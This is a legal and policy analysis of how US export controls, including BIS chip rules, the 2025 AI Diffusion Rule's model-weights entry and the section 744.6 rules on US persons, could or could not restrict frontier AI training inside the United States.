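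The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would not require tracking of chips that stay in the United States. It covers chips sent "to or within a foreign country", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). A domestic tracking requirement could affect American data centers, because a government that tracks chips could also limit their use.

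### Letters to American chip companies

Three episodes show what is-informed letters have cost American chip companies.

On August 26, 2022, six weeks before the first chip rule, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to send certain chips to China and Russia. According to LawAI, BIS required the license because of a risk that the chips would end up in military use. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose about $400 million in expected sales to China that quarter.

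The letter also disrupted work unrelated to Chinese customers. Nvidia was doing part of its development of the H100 in China and shipping orders through Hong Kong, and it told investors that the letter might delay the chip. Officials fixed the problem within a week. By September 1 they had authorized the exports Nvidia needed to finish the H100 and to support American customers who already owned A100s. This accidental disruption is the nearest thing on record to an export letter hurting the supply of AI chips to Americans.

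On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip for that market and could not easily sell it elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also lost another $2.5 billion in sales that quarter. Three months later, the administration reversed course and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

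The third episode concerned chip design software. Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip without it, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of it. In late May 2025 BIS told all three by letter that they needed licenses to sell it to China. Synopsys, which earned about 16 percent of its revenue there, withdrew its financial forecasts. BIS canceled the requirement on July 2 as part of a trade settlement with Beijing.

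In each case, a private notice immediately changed a large company's business. Every company complied, partly because Commerce has imposed heavy fines on others in the chip industry. When an industry is concentrated, the government needs to contact only a few companies, as it did with the software letters. But every letter restricted sales to foreign customers, and the H20 and software requirements lasted only a few months.

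### A chip's journey to Texas

Nvidia's sale of chips to an American company for use in Texas is not an export. If the chips come from Taiwan, their arrival is an import, which the government can tax under other laws. It does this with H200 chips bound for China, which first travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing. The importer pays a 25 percent tariff, and the exporter needs a license to send the chips on to China. That license requirement does not apply to chips that stay in Texas, because they are never exported from the United States.

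BIS has considerable power over chips that are still abroad. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a chip made in Taiwan can be subject to the EAR before it reaches the United States.

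In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip, and it counted any chip made with American machines as American. Allen and Goldston observe that this definition effectively includes every chip on earth. The November 2026 rule did not change the worldwide scope of the version for advanced computing chips.

This jurisdiction matters because making a chip involves several acts for which BIS can require a license. A *foundry* is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the largest, TSMC, is in Taiwan.

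| Step | Typical route | Status under export law |
|---|---|---|
| The designer sends the finished layout to the foundry | California to Taiwan | Export of technology |
| The foundry prints the chips on silicon wafers | Within one company in Taiwan | No regulated act |
| A supplier delivers memory for the chips | South Korea to Taiwan | Reexport, if the memory is subject to the EAR |
| Another company packages the chips | Within Taiwan, or Taiwan to Malaysia | In-country transfer or reexport |
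| A manufacturer builds them into servers | Within Taiwan, or Taiwan to Mexico | In-country transfer or reexport |
| The servers go to the data center | Taiwan or Mexico to Texas | Import |

A chip's layout is a set of files that specifies where every transistor and wire goes. It counts as technology under the statute, so sending it to a foundry in Taiwan is an export in the ordinary sense. An American chip designer therefore makes a regulated export every time it orders a new chip from a foundry abroad, even if every finished chip will go to Texas.

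### Restricting the designs

LawAI does not mention foundries in its discussion of export controls, and Allen and Goldston treat the chip supply chain as a means of restricting China. The case for using the supply chain to restrict American buyers is inferred from the rules, and the government has announced no plan to do so.

Taiwan is not in any of the country groups for which the November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips and related technology. BIS could require licenses for Taiwan by amending the rule or by sending letters to the handful of American companies that design nearly all of America's AI chips, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Amazon. It could then refuse the licenses or grant them with conditions.

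Refusing a license would block new designs first. TSMC already has the layouts for chips in production and could keep making them, so American data centers would still receive the current generation but miss the next one. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so the loss would become serious within a year or two. Production of existing chips might also suffer, because designers and foundries keep exchanging corrections and test data, and each message from California containing controlled technology would also need a license.

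To cut off the current generation, BIS would have to restrict later steps, such as the delivery of memory from South Korea or the handover of wafers to a packaging company. It already regulates some of these steps. BIS's foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the presumption applies when they seek to "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" such chips.

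One way to overcome the presumption is for the chip's designer to be on a list that BIS approves. A rule of April 2026 gave designers until December 31 to apply. BIS has therefore set up much of the paperwork it would need to decide whose chips a foundry may make. It also kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing license exception, which lets controlled items move to manufacturers abroad without individual licenses. If BIS withdrew the exception and extended the license requirement to Taiwan, deliveries could stall within weeks.

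BIS could also restrict training more subtly, by attaching conditions to export licenses. It could license the export of a chip layout on the condition that the designer not sell the resulting chips to anyone training a model above a certain size. A developer in Texas training such a model would need no license, but its supplier would have promised the government not to sell to it. The H200 rule offers some precedent, since it already makes permission to export depend on what a company does for its customers at home. However, that condition gives Americans more chips, and it applies to sales to China, where the government has an obvious reason to bargain. A condition that denied chips to Americans would be much harder to describe as an export control.

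Making chips in the United States would avoid part of the problem. Sending a layout to TSMC's plant in Arizona is not an export, although showing it to a Taiwanese engineer there on a work visa is a deemed export. In October 2025 that plant produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the chips still had to be packaged in Taiwan, and shipping a wafer there is an export. Companies are building packaging plants in Arizona. Once those plants can handle enough volume, designers will be able to keep the whole process inside the country, and a threat to their exports would probably make them do so sooner.

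### How long installed chips would last

Even a complete cutoff would leave American developers with every chip they already had. Using those chips is not an export, and BIS has been cautious about installed chips even overseas. In its May 2026 guidance on data centers abroad with Chinese-owned customers, BIS (2026) told bona fide operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had.

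The November rule is tougher. Operators already providing large amounts of computing to such customers must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. The government is using future deliveries as leverage over chips it can't easily reach. A similar threat might work on a developer in Texas that expected to need more chips, but it wouldn't work on one that already had enough for its planned training run.

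Chips wear out slowly. If a tenth of a company's chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would have 73 percent left after three years and 59 percent after five. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, though it would lose some revenue.

A freeze on new chips would hurt developers more by preventing growth. The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Suppose a developer has just finished a three-month run using all its chips, and wants each new model to use four times as much computation as the last. With no new chips, the next run would take a year and the one after that four years. Better training methods would shorten those times, but the developer would soon have to settle for smaller increases in computation.

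China has already faced a similar cutoff. Allen and Goldston describe a leading model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2024, 19 months after the October 2022 rule, and reportedly trained on A100s stockpiled before the rule. DeepSeek trained its better-known R1 model, released in January 2025, on H800s, which had been restricted for 15 months by then. The comparison isn't exact, because Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips legally and smuggled others. But American developers would start with far larger stocks, so a cutoff would probably take years to stop frontier training, if it ever did.

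### Obstacles to using the controls this way

The limits in ECRA's policy statement, especially the necessity requirement, are a serious legal obstacle. The government would have to explain why sending a chip layout to Taiwan had become dangerous after decades as a routine practice, when the finished chips come back to the United States.

BIS could best defend the control by pointing to the risk of diversion. The November 2026 rule cites that risk for all five of the countries it added, and chips made in Taiwan have ended up in Chinese hands. But a control designed to prevent diversion would still allow shipments to a known data center in Texas, so if BIS refused licenses for those, its reason would look like a pretext. A chip designer might struggle to persuade a court of this, because ECRA exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies.

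Foreign governments would object as well. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers would lose their largest customers because of a dispute inside the United States. Washington needs foreign governments' help to keep chips from China, since the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines and Japan makes other essential equipment. Allen and Goldston quote an American official who admitted after the 2022 rule that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Taiwan and South Korea would have little reason to help if Washington was also keeping chips from Americans.

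The damage would be hard to confine to frontier training because hospitals, banks, the Defense Department and allied countries' data centers use the same chips. Meanwhile, Chinese companies with their own designs and foundries would keep making chips. A licensing system could exempt harmless users, but BIS would then have to judge thousands of domestic purchases from a point in the supply chain far from the buyers.

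The Defense Production Act would be a more direct way to ration chips at home than export controls. It lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defense, and LawAI suggests that he could in theory use it to give scarce chips only to developers that meet safety requirements. LawAI calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use and considers it unlikely, because no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

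## The 2025 rule on closed model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted chips and also added the weights of the most powerful AI models to the Commerce Control List, as ECCN 4E091. BIS never enforced this entry, but it is the closest the government has come to a general export control on what a frontier training run produces.

### What the entry covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, to reexport them, or to transfer them within a foreign country.

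In the number 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The E mattered because the deemed export rule does not cover object code. If BIS had classified weights as object code, a company could have given them to a foreigner in California without the transfer counting as an export.

The entry did not cover published weights. A company could also take a published model, train it further and keep the result private without needing a license to export it, as long as the extra training stayed under 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a moving threshold described below, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself has 2.5.)

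### Counting to 10²⁶

The rule included a method for counting training operations. For each piece of training data, a simple model takes two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. A language model with a trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data, each a fragment of a word.

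Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second. Dividing 10²⁶ by that gives 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table applies the same 40 percent to other clusters:

| Cluster | Useful operations per chip per second | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 289 days |
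| 100,000 H100s | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29 days |
| 100,000 B200s | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 13 days |
| 1,000,000 B200s | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 31 hours |

When the rule came out, the threshold was just above the frontier. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason for its article *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* that every existing model was below it. But outside estimates put Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released soon after, in February 2025, at several times the threshold.

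Developers seldom publish these figures, but the leading closed models of late 2026 almost certainly exceed the threshold. This inference rests on the computing limits BIS set for approved foreign data centers, which it meant to be about a year behind what the most advanced models would need. The limit for the end of 2026 equals about 270,000 H100s. If BIS was right, leading developers needed that many by the end of 2025, and a cluster of that size reaches 10²⁶ operations in 11 days.

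BIS also anticipated that a developer could try to avoid the count by training a large model, having it write training data, and teaching a smaller model from that data. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating the data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, those spent on training it. Suppose a company trains a closed model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, spends 10²⁴ more on generating unpublished data, and trains a second model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of which use that data. The second model's total is 1.11 × 10²⁶, so the entry covers it, although neither training run reached the threshold alone.

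### The moving threshold

BIS saw little point in restricting a closed model if anyone could download one as good. The entry therefore excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. Officials would identify the best published model by its scores on widely used benchmarks.

If matching the best open model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the effective threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶. The threshold could not fall again when training methods improved, because BIS wanted companies to be able to rely on it. A developer could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS to classify it.

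The exclusion gave American developers limited relief, and less as open models became more efficient to train, because the test counted training operations rather than capability. If a Chinese company published an excellent model and a method for training it with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶. An American company that had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to build a model no better would still need a license to export it.

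### Where a company could send its weights

The license requirement applied to every country, but a license exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 other trusted countries: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights almost anywhere, including Brazil and India, but not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. For companies based anywhere else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, BIS would refuse a license by default.

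The exception came with security conditions, which appear in the AGORA database of AI laws under *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The building had to meet the government's own standard for highly sensitive cloud systems. The server area could have no windows, and the building needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The weights had to be on machines that held no other organization's data. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country could not have unescorted access.

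One condition dealt with slow theft over a network. If a connection could send data out fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined interface. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two trillion bytes, and six months is about 16 million seconds. For a model of that size, the condition would have covered any connection that could send out more than about 127,000 bytes a second, which is slow for a home internet line.

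The rule also covered weights that foreigners produced abroad. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule by treating a data center as a plant and its chips as major components of the plant. If a French company trained a closed model above the threshold in Paris on Nvidia chips, the weights were subject to the EAR, and the company would have needed an American license to give them to a Brazilian firm. Further training on other chips did not change this. An American developer therefore could not escape the control by moving its training to Norway.

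### Foreign staff

The rule covered deemed exports. Because the license requirement applied to weights as technology, releasing them to a foreign person in the United States would have needed a license. But BIS exempted releases to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or another trusted country. The regulation itself uses that phrase, although the introduction to the rule refers more loosely to persons employed by such companies. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* also treats the exemption as limited to permanent regular employees.

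The exemption depended on where the employer or its ultimate parent was based, not on the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could have worked with the weights without a license, but a visiting researcher who was also a Chinese citizen would have needed one. Because either headquarters was enough, the exemption also seems to have covered permanent staff of a Chinese company's subsidiary if the subsidiary was headquartered in the United States.

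The exemption probably did not cover employees from Iran, Syria or North Korea. BIS controlled the weights for two reasons, regional stability and anti-terrorism, and the exemption removed only the license requirement based on regional stability. As written, the rule would still have required a developer to get a license before showing its weights to an employee whose most recent citizenship was Iranian.

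### Cloud companies that train for foreign customers

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. BIS added a warning about this arrangement to its list of red flags, the signs that should make an exporter ask questions. If a cloud company helped train a covered model for a customer whose parent company was based outside the trusted countries, BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the weights would leave the country without a license, in which case the cloud company might have aided a violation. BIS told the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

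BIS wrote that it had in mind cloud companies in the United States serving the American subsidiaries of foreign groups. A training run for such a customer could take place entirely in Texas and involve only two companies, both of which the law treats as American. The warning didn't forbid the run or require a license for it, but a cautious cloud company might have turned the customer away.

A stricter limit came with *validated end user* status, an advance approval that let a company build data centers in many countries without applying for a license each time. A company with this status, along with its parents and subsidiaries, could not train a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the trusted countries unless BIS agreed. The condition did not specify a location for the chips, so on a literal reading, an American cloud company that wanted easier access to foreign sites had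 to give up some training in the United States.

This is the rule's most direct restriction on domestic training. Cloud companies accepted it in exchange for an approval, much like the idea of attaching domestic conditions to a chip designer's export license. It affected only some foreign-owned customers, and a cloud company could avoid it by doing without the approval.

The same conditions left approved companies free to let customers use finished models. BIS added that it would restrict such use only if "equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources". The agency had evidently considered the possibility of restrictions on computing inside the United States, though the rule imposed none.

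### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued for controlling weights because the other ingredients of a model were easier to get. Model designs were often public, and a rival could reverse engineer much of the code, but without the weights it would have to repeat the training, which took thousands of advanced chips. BIS also argued that anyone who had the weights could remove the safeguards that stopped a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and that a single leak could not be undone.

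The government's experts expected models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to make such attacks significantly easier. BIS did not restrict smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign companies had comparable ones. It also wanted the most powerful models to spread in stages, so that people had time to understand each generation's risks.

Mittelsteadt objected that a large amount of training does not alone make a model intelligent or dangerous. BIS had called computing power a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. The proxy was defensible for comparing models of similar design, but it became less reliable as training methods improved. DeepSeek released R1, a strong open model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in the same month the rule came out.

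Industry was more worried about the chip limits. Nvidia and Oracle complained that the rule would weaken American companies abroad. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution told Reason that it put about 150 countries under "byzantine" limits, which would reduce demand for American chips. Mittelsteadt added that companies need foreign revenue to pay for research. That argument is strong for chips but much weaker for weights, because the rule put no new restrictions on selling access to a model over the internet, which is how most developers earn money from closed models.

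The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule did not inhibit the publication of open models in any way. BIS was less definite, writing that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now" and that the government would keep watching. Supporters of open models could reasonably fear that a later rule would drop the exclusion for open weights, since the government now had a threshold and a list entry it could use.

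The exclusion of published weights also fit poorly with the rule's purpose. A developer that wanted to give its weights to one company in Poland would probably have been refused a license, but it could lawfully have published the same weights for the whole world. BIS answered that no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In practice, developers kept such weights private more because they wanted to protect an expensive asset than because of the rule.

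### Eighteen months between withdrawal and repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced it was dropping the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it.

Accounts of this announcement differ on its date and effect. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Advanced Computing* dates it to May 12, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* to May 14. Some writers describe a repeal, and others only a decision not to enforce. The department caused some of this confusion by issuing more than one version. The headline used the word "rescission", but a PDF dated May 12 said only that the department had "initiated" one. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS had issued an updated version by May 16.

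Only a notice in the Federal Register could repeal the rule, and none appeared that year. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a BIS advisory committee in June that she would advise companies to follow the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Her advice was sensible because a later official can withdraw a promise not to enforce a rule.

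In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look at the announcement. Commerce told GAO that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished repealing it. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it also found, as Pillsbury explains, that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, and Commerce had not sent this one.

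A draft replacement reached the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a small technology site, reports that the government then withdrew it. Entry 4E091 therefore remained in the regulations when the government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as already rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) more accurately describes a policy of not enforcing it.

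Commerce relied on other legal provisions for its June order. The 2025 rule would have been a poor basis for the order because it did not restrict online access to models and exempted most of Anthropic's foreign staff.

BIS formally repealed the 2025 rule in its chip rule of November 19, 2026, 18 months after the announcement, and appears not to have replaced 4E091. Mayer Brown suggested in June that BIS could list powerful models under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that don't yet have their own entry.

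### If the rule had stayed

The engineer in Texas could have trained a model of any size under the rule, and the company would not have needed to register the run, report it or ask permission. The classification would have affected the company's work only if it wanted to export the weights, in which case it would have had to count the operations used in training.

Unlike the encryption controls of the 1990s, the rule would probably not have weakened American products. Developers had little reason to stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations, because foreigners could still use the stronger model over the internet. If anything, the rule favored training at home, because it required American companies with validated end user status for building abroad to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

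The rule's larger effect would have been to make further controls easier to impose. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes it as a foundation for extensive controls on frontier models themselves. With 4E091 in force, officials would not have had to argue that weights were controlled technology. That advantage would have been modest, because access to weights is probably a release of technology even without a list entry, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, and an is-informed letter can cover an unlisted item.

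The exemption for foreign employees mattered more. It was one sentence in a regulation, and ECRA lets BIS change its regulations without advance notice or public comment. Without that sentence, every American developer with models above the threshold would have needed licenses for its foreign researchers to keep working with the weights. Deleting it could have slowed training within days at a company that relied on those researchers, although American citizens and green card holders could have continued the run.

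## The rule against Americans supporting foreign weapons and intelligence work

The controls on chips and model weights apply only when an item moves or someone receives it. One export control rule has no such condition, because it regulates what Americans do to help certain weapons programs and foreign intelligence agencies. For example, an American consultant living in Singapore needs a license from BIS to arrange for a German pump to go to a missile factory in Pakistan, even if the pump contains no American technology and never enters the United States. If any existing export rule could stop a training run in Texas, it is most likely this one.

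### Who needs a license, and for what

The Commerce Department first restricted Americans' help with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons in 1991, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). In 2018, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) wrote the power to impose such restrictions into statute and extended it to foreign military intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, that power covers activities "relating to specific" weapons, plants, projects and services.

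BIS uses this power through section 744.6 of the EAR. That section defines a *US person* as a US citizen, green card holder, or protected refugee or asylee anywhere in the world; a company organized under American law, including its foreign branches; or anyone in the United States. A Chinese researcher in Texas on a work visa is therefore a foreign person under the deemed export rule but a US person under section 744.6.

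The section covers fewer subjects than the statute allows. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, listed five in August 2026:

| Subject | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except a list of exempt ones |
| Missiles | Countries that raise missile concerns, and Cuba |
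| Chemical or biological weapons | Any country |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | Countries outside the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on such goods |
| Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela |

Section 744.6 takes its definition of military intelligence from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The definition covers only agencies that belong to a country's armed forces or national guard. It includes the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department but not the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency.

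*Support* has a very wide meaning. It includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries and "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed use or user, such as by financing, storing, servicing or negotiating. Before 2021, Americans needed a license only if they knew their work would "directly assist" a listed program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) replaced those words with "support".

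BIS also defines knowledge broadly. The definition includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, and BIS infers that awareness when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts, so a contractor can't escape the rule by declining to ask who the customer is.

BIS must refuse a license for work that would make a "material contribution" to a listed weapon, and it applies a presumption of denial to military intelligence work. The rule does not apply where another department already licenses or prohibits the activity, so the State Department handles most help with munitions.

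### Americans in Chinese chip plants

The chip rule of October 2022 contained the most ambitious use of this power so far. The regulation itself served as an is-informed letter to all US persons, notifying them that they needed a license for certain work for Chinese chip plants, even if every item involved was foreign.

Section 744.6 lets BIS require a license for an activity that "could involve" support for a listed use. BIS declared that work on advanced chips could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, and it did not have to show that any particular plant was helping to build one. The connection is indirect, because somebody has to put the chips in a computer and then use it to design a weapon. A government lawyer who wanted to apply the rule to AI training would start with this precedent.

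The restriction covers people who authorize or carry out deliveries to the plants or service the equipment there, but not those who only do the paperwork. BIS later excluded individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in countries that cooperate closely on export controls, unless the company's majority owner is based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An American engineer employed by a Dutch toolmaker therefore doesn't need a license under this rule to service a Chinese plant, but one employed by the plant's Chinese owner does. Although BIS connected chips to weapons loosely, it also limited the restriction to work involving China and other embargoed destinations.

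### The 2024 proposals

Since 2022 the statute has covered support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to use more of that authority. Americans would have needed a license to support the armed forces of any country under an American arms embargo, or to help produce military goods for those countries. One of BIS's examples was helping an electronics company develop advanced chips that such a country's armed forces had ordered.

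The proposal also covered the civilian intelligence agencies of 45 countries and private companies doing intelligence work for those agencies. Besides China and Russia, the countries included Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Even routine IT services for one of these agencies could have required a license, so an AI developer that ran an office assistant for Saudi intelligence would probably have needed one. BIS planned a separate rule on foreign security services, such as national police.

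BIS took comments until September 27, 2024, but appears never to have adopted the proposal. The regulation still covered only military intelligence in August 2026, and Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions no final version. BIS could revive the proposal without new legislation. The rule would then affect more of a developer's foreign customers but still not cover a model the developer trained for itself.

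In the same proposal, BIS described a longstanding policy that the rule on US persons does not apply to published information or fundamental research. Under that policy, publishing a model's weights does not count as supporting the people who download them. LawAI reports an argument that providing access to a model may sometimes be unlawful support, which would let BIS restrict open software by regulating conduct instead of speech. BIS's policy makes that argument hard to apply to published models, but it doesn't protect a developer that sells access to a closed one.

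### Training models for Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on May 13, 2025, explained how the bureau would apply its weapons and military intelligence rules to AI training. It said that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" weapons and military intelligence uses in China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

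Two of the activities BIS listed involve chips: exporting them to a cloud company, and changing the use or user of chips already abroad. The third is supporting the training of AI models "for or on behalf of" a party headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau, for which a US person may need a license even if nothing is exported. BIS set no minimum size for the model and did not limit the warning to training abroad. An American cloud company could therefore need a license to train a model in Texas for a Chinese customer.

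The statement is unclear about what the cloud company has to know before it needs a license. Under the introduction, the company must know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The passage on US persons mentions only knowledge that the work may assist training for a party from one of those countries. If a Chinese retailer wants a model to recommend clothes, the cloud company needs no license under the introduction but might need one if the later passage is read on its own.

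The introduction is more reliable, because section 744.6 contains no general ban on Americans working for Chinese companies, and a policy statement cannot add one. Lawyers have nevertheless advised caution. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reads "for or on behalf of" as including indirect arrangements. According to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, such guidance gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement, even though it is not a regulation. A company that has read BIS's warning will find it harder to claim that it did not suspect its customer.

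The statement does not cover an American developer training its own model, because the training is not for a party in an embargoed country. Commerce would have to read section 744.6 more aggressively to stop that training run.

### The argument from theft

Suppose Commerce told the company in Texas that its training run supports Chinese military intelligence because Chinese hackers are likely to steal the weights. The rule's wording partly supports this argument. The engineer's job is "employment", and stolen weights would "benefit" the agency that got them. If the company knew that its security could not keep out a determined foreign government, Commerce could treat that as awareness of a high probability of theft.

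BIS could impose the license requirement immediately by sending the company an "is-informed" letter. The company would then have to stop the work and apply for a license, which BIS would review under a presumption of denial.

A company does not perform a service for thieves when they steal from it. The rule's examples of support, such as financing and storing, are things a person does "in furtherance of" a listed use or user, which suggests that support means work directed toward that use or user. If a risk of theft counted as support, American makers of jet engines and medicines would need licenses to continue their own research.

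Section 744.6 also lacks the language about an "unacceptable risk" of diversion that lets BIS send letters about exported items. The words "could involve" lower the standard for sending a notice, but the activity must still resemble support as the regulation defines it, and that definition depends on what the US person knows. Someone with a general fear of hackers does not know that a particular military agency will obtain the weights. Commerce could strengthen its case with evidence of a specific plot, but the obvious response to such a plot would be better security. If the plotters worked for the Ministry of State Security, the current rule would not apply.

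The statute is also a weaker basis for a notice about intelligence than for one about weapons. In the U.S. Code, the provision that authorizes individual notices to US persons refers to a list of weapons, chemical plants and maritime nuclear projects that does not include intelligence services. When BIS extended section 744.6 to military intelligence in 2021, it relied on the Secretary's general authority to take other necessary actions. A court might accept that authority as a basis for restricting an American who knowingly works for a foreign spy agency, but it would be a weak basis for halting a company's own research.

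### The argument from weapons

Commerce would have a better argument if tests showed that a partly trained model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The statute requires a license for activities that "may support" the design, development or production of such weapons, and expressly allows individual notices. If BIS found that more training would make a material contribution to a weapon, it would have to refuse a license.

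Commerce might not need to identify a foreign customer. Section 744.6 covers chemical and biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide", which on a literal reading includes a weapon made in the United States. A court might still limit an export statute to foreign weapons programs, but the text is less clear on this point than it is for military intelligence.

The company's best reply is that the statute covers activities relating to "specific" weapons. A general-purpose model that could help a future criminal is not connected to any weapon that exists or that anyone is known to be planning. If the statute required no such connection, a manufacturer of laboratory freezers might need a license to stay in business, because a weapons maker could use its freezers. The rule also applies only if the company knows that its work may assist a weapons effort, and knowing that a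 model could be misused is different from knowing that somebody is likely to misuse it.

Commerce could answer that it tied Chinese chip plants to weapons in 2022 without identifying a specific weapon. That precedent helps its case, but the 2022 restriction covered deliveries and services to identifiable foreign plants, while a domestic training run may have no foreign participant. Commerce would have a strong case against a developer training a biology model for a customer it suspected of weapons work, but its case against a developer of a general-purpose model with no such customer would probably fail.

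The list omits many of the dangers that worry officials, including cyberattacks on banks or power grids and AI systems that escape human control. To cover such a danger, Commerce would have to connect it to a listed weapon or military intelligence agency, or ask Congress to add it to the list.

These limits might not help a developer immediately. The chip companies that received letters complied, and an AI developer would probably do the same while it applied for a license or went to court. A notice with a weak legal basis could still interrupt training for weeks or months.

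### A different law for cloud customers

Commerce used a different statute when it wanted to find out which foreigners were training powerful models on American chips. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. LawAI explains that the companies would also have had to report any transaction with a foreigner that could lead to the training of an advanced model usable for malicious cyber activity.

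The proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate transactions involving foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. In January 2021, President Trump had invoked the act in *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* to deal with foreign hackers who used American cloud services. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reports on training.

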